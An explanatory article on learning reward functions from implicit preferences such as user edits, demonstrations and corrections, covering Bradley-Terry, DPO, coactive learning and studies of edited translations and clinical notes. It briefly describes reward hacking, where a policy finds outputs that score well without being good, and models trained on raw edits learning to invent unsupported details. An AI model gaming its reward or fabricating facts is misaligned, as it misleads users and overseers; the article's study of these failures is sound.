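# Learning rewards from implicit preferences: user edits, demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning

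## How can something a person does count as evidence about what they want?

Learning rewards from implicit preferences is a branch of machine learning that uses people's behaviour to infer what they want from an AI system. The evidence might be that someone edited a draft, did a task by hand, kept or deleted a suggestion, or asked the system to try again. A learning method uses this evidence to estimate a reward, a number for how good an output is, and then trains the system to produce outputs with higher rewards. The field grew out of two earlier methods. Inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2000, recovers a goal from the behaviour of someone who is already good at the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known as a method behind ChatGPT, people pick the better of two outputs.

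Picking the better of two outputs gives a fairly clear signal, but someone has to make the comparison specifically to provide it. Everyday behaviour produces data without that extra work. However, a person who deletes a sentence isn't answering a question, so learning from the deletion requires a theory of how deletions relate to what people want. The most general theory available treats every such act as a choice and starts from what else the person could have done.

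### An assistant that drafts emails

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which a user types a few words about an email they need, an assistant writes a draft, and the user fixes whatever is wrong with it before sending. Here x is everything the assistant can use (the instruction, the text already in the document, perhaps the user's calendar), and y is the draft. The assistant's policy, π(y | x), is the probability it assigns to each possible draft given x.

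A language model builds the draft one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a decision process that lacks a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule appends that token to the text. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which can serve as the reward, but finishing an email produces no comparable result.

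A reward function r(x, y) would fill the gap by giving each draft a number. Nobody can write that function down, not even the user, who may not be aware of all their own preferences, so developers estimate it with a reward model. This is a trained network, usually a language model with one small extra layer, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score usually applies to the whole response, so the email counts as one action rather than a few hundred, one for each token.

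There are two main ways to change the policy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example emails and raises the probability of their tokens. Reinforcement learning has the policy write its own emails, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored well while lowering the probability of those that scored badly. SFT therefore needs good emails to copy, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell good emails from bad. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became the standard around the time of ChatGPT, used both. By Lambert's account, its developers fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages, and much of their reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, such as checking against the known answer to a mathematics problem. No such check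 exists for whether an email to a colleague strikes the right tone, so that reward has to come from people.

### Being asked, and not being asked

The explicit way to learn what someone wants is a preference comparison, in which an annotator sees two drafts and says which is better. Misra and colleagues stress that this task is artificial. Nobody does it for its own sake, so annotators need to be paid and their labels typically need a quality check. The user of the email assistant, by contrast, edits a draft because they need the email, and so has a stake in getting it right.

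Implicit preferences are the traces a user leaves while doing their own work. Given a draft email, they might edit it, send it untouched, delete it, reply "shorter, please", or discard it and write the email themselves, which makes it a demonstration. A demonstration is an implicit preference if the user wrote it for their own reasons, as with an email they sent last month, but not if a contractor wrote it for a training set. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies clicks, copies and skips, describes the trade-off between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback interrupts the user and is costly to collect, but it contains definite positives and definite negatives. Logs of ordinary use are cheap and plentiful, but they contain no definite negatives.

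### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

Comparisons are the easier signal to turn into a reward, and the mathematics carries over to the rest. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend on their rewards as follows:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

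Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two emails have equal rewards, each has a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better email a probability of 0.731, and a gap of 2 gives it 0.881. To train a reward model, developers choose the parameters that make the comparisons people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the data. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, so adding 100 to the reward of every reply to the same prompt changes none of them.

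With a reward model in hand, one might simply train the policy to maximise the score. That goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and a policy under enough pressure finds odd responses that score well without being good (reward hacking). Practitioners therefore add a cost for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as SFT left it. The objective becomes

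maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E averages over prompts and over the drafts that π writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over those same drafts of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started.

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is short. Move the KL term inside the average and divide through by −β. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

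E[ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now define a new policy by reweighting the old one:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the expression above gives KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x) for each prompt. Only the first term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π_r are identical. So the best policy is π_r, which is the reference policy times exp(reward/β), rescaled.

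For example, suppose the assistant can write a short, medium or long email, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. With β = 1, the best policy writes them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Halving β changes these to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The long email's probability stays above zero for any positive β because the penalty discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one email.

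The same equation also runs backwards. Take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the log-ratio reward. For the three emails with β = 1, it is 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. These values are one apart, like the true rewards, and adding log Z = 1.31 gives back 2, 1 and 0. Anyone who has both policies can therefore compute the reward for which the tuned policy would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't matter here, because neither the Bradley-Terry rule nor the optimal policy depends on it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by such a constant, exactly one has the log-ratio form, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

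Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows in one step. Put the rearranged reward into the Bradley-Terry rule. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears on both sides of the difference and cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written purely in terms of policies, and the training loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

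with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. There is no separate reward model, and the policy does not have to write anything during training. Each update raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight. Lambert reports that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, the rejected one further, and that controlled comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead. Developers of leading models still use DPO a great deal because it is simple.

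One caution about the log-ratio reward: the algebra guarantees it only for a policy that really is optimal for some reward of interest. Any language model yields log-ratios, good or bad. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models of this sort with ordinary ones that have the same data, the same loss and the same underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. The title gives away which come off worse. ("Implicit" there refers to the log-ratio and has nothing to do with implicit preferences.)

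The DPO loss is computed from a preferred response and a rejected one, regardless of where they come from. A user's edited version can serve as the preferred response and the original draft as the rejected one. But nobody showed the user those two texts and asked them to choose, so the Bradley-Terry rule may not describe what the user did.

### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to handle this. Their subject is robots, but little depends on that. They treat any human signal as a choice from a set of options C, whether or not anyone laid the options out. A grounding ψ maps each option to something the reward function can score, namely a trajectory, which is a course of action from start to finish. (Pressing an off button has no reward of its own; what the robot does afterwards has.) The person then picks according to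 the Boltzmann model:

P(c | r, C) = exp(κ · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(κ · r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C

If an option is compatible with several trajectories, their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)). The rationality coefficient κ (β in the paper) measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At κ = 0, they choose at random. As κ approaches infinity, they never err, and the choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every other option in C. With two options and κ = 1, the model is the Bradley-Terry rule. The best policy under the KL penalty has the same form, with 1/β in place of κ, where β is the penalty's coefficient, and the reference policy as an extra weight.

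| Signal | Options | Grounding | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each stands for itself | Two drafts side by side |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Each stands for itself | Every email the user could have written |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point | Every edit the user could have made, each standing for the draft with that edit in it |
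| Switching off | Off, or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the path the robot was about to complete | Stop: the draft as far as it got. Nothing: the finished draft |

The row for switching off best shows why this is useful. A person who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so the choice implies that they preferred the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. Without that alternative for comparison, switching off would seem to carry no information about what they want.

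The table leaves some freedom in how to interpret a correction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a choice between only two options, the robot's original path and the corrected one. Jeon and colleagues also include this version and call it "improvement". An edited email could likewise be read as evidence that the user prefers the new text to the draft, or that they prefer it to every other edit they might have made. The second claim is much stronger, and an edit made in a hurry hardly supports it.

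A request for revision counts as language feedback. The options are the things the user could have said, and each corresponds to all the drafts consistent with it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. The robot could comply by never moving, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stay put. A learner that considers what the person could have said instead will avoid this mistake. For the same reason, it will not treat "shorter, please" as a request for a blank page. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also fits numerical ratings and descriptions of good features into this scheme. The kind of feedback a user gives can itself be a choice. A user who deletes a draft could have edited it instead, which suggests that the draft was far from what they wanted.

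The exponential is the least secure part of the Boltzmann model. Jeon and colleagues justify it by assuming that people settle for good enough, so their choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann model has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a smaller κ. This argument makes the model a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else about how people err, but it isn't evidence that people err in this way.

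### What one email is worth

Suppose the learner in the example of the three email replies does not know the user's taste. Under one hypothesis, the user likes brevity, and the short, medium and long replies have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Under the other, the user likes thoroughness, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. In both cases, κ = 1.

The user first writes an email unprompted, choosing the short one from all three options. If the user likes brevity, the probability of this choice is e²/(e² + e + 1) = 0.665. If they like thoroughness, it is 1/(1 + e + e²) = 0.090. The ratio is 7.4 to 1, so a learner that started with equal probabilities for the two preferences now gives brevity a probability of 0.88.

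Suppose instead the user sees the short and medium emails side by side and picks the short one. The probability of this choice is 0.731 if the user prefers brevity and 0.269 if they prefer thoroughness, a ratio of 2.7 to 1. The learner ends with a probability of 0.73 that the user prefers brevity.

| Signal | If the user likes brevity | If the user likes thoroughness | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the short email unprompted | 0.665 | 0.090 | 7.4 to 1 |
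| Prefers the short email to the medium one | 0.731 | 0.269 | 2.7 to 1 |

The user ends up with the same email both times, but writing it from scratch gives stronger evidence because the user also passed over the long email. The two hypotheses differ most on how the short email compares with the long one. The medium email is worth 1 under both, so choosing the short email over it is weaker evidence. Comparing only the short and long emails would also have given 7.4 to 1, so the number of alternatives alone doesn't determine the strength of the evidence. But someone would have to think of asking for that comparison, whereas a user who writes from scratch chooses among all the alternatives. The drawback of writing from scratch is that about a quarter of the time the user writes the medium email, which is equally likely under both hypotheses and so doesn't help the learner decide between them.

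If signals are independent given the reward, their likelihood ratios multiply. When someone writes a short email unprompted and then chooses the short email in a comparison, the combined ratio is 7.4 × 2.7, or about 20 to 1. All these figures depend on κ. At κ = 0.5, the unprompted email alone gives only 2.7 to 1.

Demonstrations keep their advantage in larger problems, but only while data is limited. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person never errs. A comparison then puts one constraint on the possible weights, while a demonstration adds one for every alternative it beats. In Jeon and colleagues' grid world, a robot has to get past a rug to a goal. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal rules out weights that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration gives information about both. When Larian and colleagues allowed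 five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards. With unlimited data, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. This is because a perfect demonstration only shows that the best course of action beats the others, while comparisons can also rank two mediocre ones. When Jeon and colleagues let a program choose its own queries, demonstrations were likewise most useful at the start and comparisons later on. Both results come from simulations with error-free choosers. They give some reason to collect both kinds of signal, but don't settle whether a language model needs comparisons at all.

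### When the learner has the wrong options in mind

Unless the feedback is an explicit comparison, the learner has to guess which options the person was choosing between, a risk Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when the guess is wrong. Their opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy wrapping. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

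A learner that is wrong about which options the user considered can infer the opposite of what they like. In the example of the three emails, suppose the user likes brevity but thinks of only the medium and long versions, and writes the medium one. If the learner assumes the choice was between those two, the odds shift 2.7 to 1 towards brevity, which is correct. If it assumes the user considered all three, the medium email is equally likely under both hypotheses and the odds don't change. If it assumes the choice was between short and medium, the odds shift 2.7 to 1 towards thoroughness, even though the user chose sensibly given their taste for brevity.

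Freedman and colleagues found this reversal in simulation. A simulated person picked the best path available to them across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the reward by assuming the person had a different set of paths to choose from. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five classes, by whether the person had access to the best path and by how the two sets overlapped. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right set.

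Most mismatches did little harm. The median regret was zero in every class, and the mean was also close to zero when the best path was open to the person. When only the robot's set contained the best path, the mean was 0.23 if that set also included every path the person had considered, and 2.06 if it left some of them out. The worst of the 24 cases in this last class had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for about half of the class's mean. This is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst path in the robot's set, and when it is, the inference points in the opposite direction from the truth.

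Their advice is to err towards assuming too many options. This works in the email example, where the learner that allowed for all three gained nothing but was not misled. But it fails in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was assuming too many options. If a person considered only one option, taking it is no evidence of what they like, but any alternative the learner assumes they considered will make it look like evidence.

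Product logs contain many cases like this. In Wang and colleagues' model, a user copies a response when they both like it and are in a position to act on that by copying it. People who look up facts copy good answers into their notes, but people having an open-ended conversation rarely copy anything, even when they are pleased with the responses. Counting every uncopied response as a rejection assumes that the user considered copying it and decided not to. The email assistant has the same problem with an unsent draft, because the user may have disliked it or may have phoned the recipient instead.

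## How does a user's edit become a training signal?

When a user edits a draft and sends it, the log holds the context x, the draft y and the edited version y′. Misra and colleagues point out that this record supports three kinds of learning that researchers usually study separately. The edited version can be used as an example for SFT, the two texts as a preference for y′ over y, and the amount of editing, with its sign reversed, as a reward.

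Suppose a user asks the assistant to tell Maria that a meeting has moved to Thursday. The draft reads "Hi Maria, I hope you are well. The meeting has moved to Thursday." The user changes it to "Hi Maria, the meeting has moved to Thursday at 3."

SFT raises the probability of each word in the edited version. The assistant learns to leave out the pleasantry, but it also learns to put a time after the day, even though x doesn't give one. SFT doesn't use the draft, so "I hope you are well" becomes less likely only because other words become more likely.

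DPO trains on both texts and raises the probability of the edited email relative to the draft, so it directly penalizes the pleasantry in the draft. Both emails open with "Hi Maria", which adds the same amount to each log-ratio. These amounts cancel, so training acts on the text that follows.

Treating the edit as a cost reduces it to one number, usually the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If we count words and ignore capitals and punctuation, the user deleted five words and added two, so the distance is 7, or 0.54 per word of the 13-word draft. A developer can train a model to predict this distance and then use reinforcement learning to favour drafts with a low predicted distance. The developer can tell from the distance how bad the draft was but not why, and two of the seven changes concern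 a time that the assistant could not have known.

The readings also differ on drafts that the user sends unchanged. For SFT, such a draft is a good example, and a reading that penalizes edits gives it zero penalty. As a preference pair it is useless, because the "preferred" and "rejected" texts are identical and the DPO loss is the same whatever the policy does. Treating edits as preferences can therefore waste a lot of data. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used corrections that human post-editors had made to machine translations. The editors had left 57% of the 9,290 English–Russian translations unchanged, compared with 6% of the 7,000 English–German ones.

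Edit distance is an imperfect measure of how much work a draft takes to correct. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, timed four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 model-written answers. Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.68 with editing time. The experts could paste from reference material, and a measure that counts a pasted or moved block as a single operation reached 0.81 once it took that material into account. In a second dataset, from five translators, Levenshtein distance correlated more strongly with keystrokes (0.82 to 0.91) than with time (0.55 to 0.73). It can miss time spent thinking, since an editor who takes five minutes to find and change one wrong digit produces a distance of only 1.

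### The edit only has to be an improvement

People tend to stop editing when a text is good enough. Supervised fine-tuning uses the edited text as the target, so the model learns to write emails that are good enough. Treating the edit as a preference only requires assuming that the edited version is better than the draft.

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, built a theory on this weaker assumption, with search engines in mind. In coactive learning, the system proposes something, the user returns something somewhat better, and the system never sees a score. The theory measures the quality of the user's feedback by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

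r(x, y′) − r(x, y) ≥ α · [r(x, y*) − r(x, y)] − ξ

Here y* is the best possible response, α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and ξ allows for edits that fall short or make the response worse. The user in the previous section who likes brevity gives the short, medium and long emails rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the assistant drafts the long email and the user trims it to the medium one, the edit gains 1 out of a possible 2, so α = 0.5.

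The learning algorithm, the preference perceptron, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. After each edit, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. If length is the only feature, shortening the long email to the medium one gives length a negative weight, so the next draft is the short email, which the user has never written. SFT on the same edit would have trained the model to write the medium email.

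Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds the average shortfall from the best response is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (Σξ) / (αT)

where R limits the size of the features and w* holds the user's true weights. With no bad edits, four times as many rounds halve the bound, while halving α doubles it. The proof sets two facts against each other. The system always shows the response that scores highest under its current weights, so the user's version never scores higher under those weights, and this keeps the length of the weight vector from growing faster than √T. But each real improvement pushes the weights towards w* by exactly the reward gained. Both can hold only if the improvements shrink on average. Since each improvement is at least a fraction α of what was possible, the drafts must be getting close to the best. No algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general.

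Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether ordinary behaviour meets the assumption, using records of 16 students who answered questions with Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list and used human judgments of relevance to see whether the ranking improved. It improved for about 60% of queries and got worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, moving the clicked results didn't change the order.

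*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley et al., 2024) applies the idea to language models. It extends the bound to any method that learns from pairs, replacing the perceptron's term with that method's cumulative error. In its algorithm, CoRLL, the policy writes one or more drafts, and the user sees the one with the highest log-ratio reward. CoRLL stores the user's version as preferred to that draft and takes a DPO step after collecting each batch of pairs, typically 64.

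In an ordinary comparison, the policy writes both texts, so the annotator can only choose between things the policy already tends to write. An editor can introduce text that the policy would rarely produce. To measure how much this helps, Tucker and colleagues simulated the editor with an "expert" model they trained by DPO on each task's existing data. The expert's log-ratio reward represented the user's preferences. In the main condition, the expert wrote five alternatives and returned the worst one that still beat the draft. In the comparison condition, the policy wrote two drafts and the simulated user always picked the better one.

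GPT-4 then judged each trained model against its untrained version:

| Feedback | Summaries: win rate | Assistant replies: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better versions | 67% | 59% |
| The same, with some versions worse than the draft | 67% | 59% |
| Error-free comparisons | 56% | 54% |

The second row is more surprising because, late in training, more than 35% of the supposed improvements to summaries and more than 45% of those to assistant replies were worse than the drafts. The policy also improved when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of each summary. These results assume an editor who can write better than the policy, and the simulated editor had the reward built in. Tucker and colleagues add that developers rarely have to choose directly between the two signals, since some products provide edits at no extra cost, while comparisons need annotators.

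### What has to be true of the user

If the edited text is better than the draft, DPO at least moves the policy in the right direction. To prove that it reaches the best policy, Misra and colleagues need a more exact model of how people edit. They write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user turns y into y′, and c(x, y) for the average edit distance between y and y′. The best policy π* minimises this distance plus the KL penalty. It has the form derived in the previous section with −c as the reward, so π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β).

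Their central assumption is what they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the best policy writes y′ three times as often as y, users given y must edit it into y′ three times as often as users given y′ edit it into y.

The Bradley-Terry rule follows from this. The pair {y, y′} can enter the log in two ways. Either the assistant drafts y and the user changes it to y′, with probability π_ref(y | x) · q(y′ | x, y), or the assistant drafts y′ and the user changes it to y, with probability π_ref(y′ | x) · q(y | x, y′). Divide the first probability by the second and use the balance equation to replace the ratio of the q terms. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving exp((c(x, y) − c(x, y′))/β). So

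P(y′ preferred to y | x) = σ( (c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β )

This is the Bradley-Terry model with reward −c/β. The paper's version omits the 1/β, which makes no difference when β = 1. For other values of β, the DPO loss matches these probabilities only if the factor of β is removed from the loss.

The balance equation requires people to make good texts worse some of the time. In the example of the three emails, the best policy at β = 1 writes the short one with probability 0.665 and the long one with probability 0.090, a ratio of 7.4. If users turn the long email into the short one 70% of the time, they must also turn the short one into the long one 9.5% of the time to satisfy the equation. Someone who likes brevity would practically never do that. For a user who never makes a text worse, the left side of the equation is infinite and the right side is 7.4. Misra and colleagues give an example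 of a user who satisfies the equation, but even this user makes good texts worse. With three possible texts and a parameter of 0.5, the user who is given the ideal text replaces it with a worse one a third of the time.

A sensible user's log still shows which of two texts is better, but not by how much. Bradley-Terry estimates the size of a reward gap from how often people choose the worse option, and if they never do, the best-fitting gap is infinite. DPO then keeps widening the gap as long as training continues. Berger and colleagues saw this problem in their translation data, where the edited version is always the preferred one. They based their training on a related loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which has a fixed target for the gap and penalises exceeding it.

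### When each reading should win

Misra and colleagues' three theorems bound how far each method can end up from π*. The bound for SFT also depends on how often users fix a draft completely. Let γ be the smallest probability, over all drafts, that a user turns the draft straight into the ideal text. One round of editing then shrinks the distance between the assistant's drafts and π* to at most 1 − γ times what it was. SFT learns to imitate the edited texts, so the remaining distance persists, even with more data of the same kind. If the distance starts at 0.5, a user with γ = 0.8 leaves at most 0.1, but one with γ = 0.1 may leave 0.45. Collecting new edits on the retrained model's drafts shrinks the distance again each round. With γ = 0.1, ten rounds would reduce it from 0.5 to about 0.17, apart from estimation error.

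DPO has no such floor if the balance equation holds, and γ doesn't appear in its bound. But the number of edits it needs grows with a coverage coefficient, which is large when the logged pairs give little information about the texts that other candidate policies would write. The number also grows with 1/σ′(V)², where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and V is the largest gap in log-ratio reward that the candidate policies allow. This factor is 26 at V = 1 and about 22,600 at V = 5.

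Learning from cost requires a cost function simple enough to learn and drafts that sometimes come close to ideal, but it doesn't require the balance equation. If there is one ideal text and the reference policy writes it one time in a thousand, the relevant coefficient, the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the reference policy's drafts, is about 1,000. The theorem also assumes a cautious learner that gives each draft the highest cost consistent with the data. Misra and colleagues found this impractical to compute for language models, so they analyse cost-based learning without testing it.

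### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues ran their experiments on two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails, from PRELUDE, an earlier test bed for learning from edits. Each article has a list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", that is hidden from the assistant. A simulated user, the language model Qwen 3 32B, is given the list and edits the assistant's drafts to match it. The assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, must infer from the article which preferences apply.

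A strong user edits for everything on the list, while a weak user edits for a random part of it each time. Both would most prefer the same text, but the weak user has a lower γ. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, trained policies on each set separately, and tested every policy for 200 rounds on a strong user. The table gives the average edit distance per token of the draft, where lower is better. A value above 1 means the user made more changes than the draft had tokens.

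| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results on summaries fit the theory of SFT well. Trained on a strong user's edits, SFT removed almost half the cost and easily beat DPO. Trained on a weak user's edits, it removed almost none, and DPO did better. But the theory doesn't explain why DPO did worse than no training at all on summaries with the strong user. Policies trained with DPO, alone or in the combined loss, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions.

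Adding the two losses gives by far the best summaries. For emails, it only ties with DPO for the strong user and is no better than leaving the model untrained for the weak user. Misra and colleagues suspect the weight on the SFT loss caused the weaker email results. They chose that weight by how well the policy predicted 200 held-out edits, but a policy can predict edits well and still write drafts that need a lot of them.

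Nobody knows in advance which column of the table a new product belongs in, so the bandit keeps all three trained policies and learns which to use. For each request, it picks the policy with the lowest average cost so far, after lowering the average for policies it has tried only a few times. It is never the best method, because it spends some rounds on worse policies, but it is always close to the best. On the paper's measure of the worst shortfall in any column, it ties with the combined loss, at 0.159 against 0.161. Its advantage is clearer in the table's average costs, where the worst shortfall is 0.08 for the bandit and 0.15 for the combined loss. The main pattern held when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time.

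Misra and colleagues ran no human study, leaving one to future work. Unlike real editors, their simulated users follow a written list, edit every time and know only what is in the context.

### What happens with real edits

Translation provides the best supply of real edits, because human post-editors routinely correct machine output before publication. Berger and colleagues trained an open model, Tower-Base, on such corrections and tracked the probabilities it assigned to the drafts and the edited versions. SFT on the edited translations also made the uncorrected drafts more likely, since the two are nearly the same text. In Russian, the probability of the drafts rose more than that of the corrections. IPO alone made both less likely.

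SFT followed by preference training worked best. For English–German, this order made the edited versions more likely, while the likelihood of the drafts stayed near or below its starting point. On an automatic quality score out of 100, English–Russian translations scored 93.6 after SFT, 72.9 after IPO alone, and 94.8 after SFT followed by a loss that combines IPO with SFT. The human-edited translations scored 93.8. IPO alone did badly because Tower-Base could hardly translate into Russian before training, and a loss that only separates two texts doesn't teach the task. This may also be why the combined loss did so well on Misra and colleagues' summaries.

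Edits also go out of date. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where the available corrections were made to translations by older systems. A post-editor fixes the worst errors and keeps the rest of the old wording, so the result is better than the old draft but often worse than what the current model would write. The coactive assumption therefore holds for the old model but often fails for the current one. Training a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 English–Hindi corrections with SFT raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by 1.8 percentage points, while training with DPO lowered it by 0.4 points.

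Their own method, StalePO, raised it by 14.9 points, and by 13.8 when professional translators did the checking. StalePO treats the corrected translation as better than the old draft but not as something to imitate. The loss lowers the probability of both, but lowers the old draft's more, while a penalty keeps the model's own original translation from becoming less likely. Another term limits how much the model's predictions can change at each token. Most of the gain was in style and fluency, which the researchers had selected the corrections to address. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the automatic check.

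The "at 3" in the email to Maria illustrates a more serious problem, which is that edits can add information the model didn't have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes from 30,000 medical visits that a commercial product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports. Such a change can be correct, since the clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague, but a model that learns to produce these details without the information behind them is learning to make things up.

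Since the real notes are private, Jeong and colleagues tested this on public hospital records. Three models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match what a clinician had written about that stay. SFT on the edited versions made all three models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. Qwen 2.5 7B's factual accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5.

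The remedy was to have GPT-5.5 label each change and undo the unsupported ones before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. With the filter, the trained model's summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases. For changes to drafts by one model, Gemma 3 4B, the labels agreed with clinicians only about 78% of the time on whether the records supported the change. DPO would need a similar filter, because it too rewards whatever the user added.

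### Professional edits as data for a reward model

All the methods so far train the policy on the edits directly. Edits can also train a separate reward model, which can then judge texts that nobody has edited. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) did this for prose style in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, using 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. The writers edited them for a research corpus, so these preferences are implicit only in that nobody asked for a comparison. There is some evidence that the edits improved the paragraphs. In the same researchers' earlier paper on the corpus, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), writers ranked text edited by other writers first, text edited by a language model second, and unedited text last.

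Each paragraph also has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The best reward model learned from both the pairs and the scores for 1,000 of the edited paragraphs. On 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets, it agreed with the human choice 74% of the time on average. OpenAI's o3 agreed 64% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than guessing, at 41%, largely because it preferred AI prose to human prose.

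The reward model's accuracy varied widely across the datasets behind this average. It scored 99.8% on a dataset that pairs human with AI writing, where a commercial AI detector scored 100%. It scored 73% on unseen paragraphs from its own corpus, 67% on pairs of human-written texts, and 51%, about chance, on judgements by ordinary users of a chatbot comparison site. It seems to have learned what trained writers dislike about AI prose, which differs from what most users prefer.

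A further test used the reward model to choose among revisions. Language models wrote 100 first drafts, and versions of the same models fine-tuned on the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked the first draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward, without seeing the reward scores. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so most of the improvement came from choosing among revisions. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores on 66% of pairs, and on 72% when the scores differed by more than one point.

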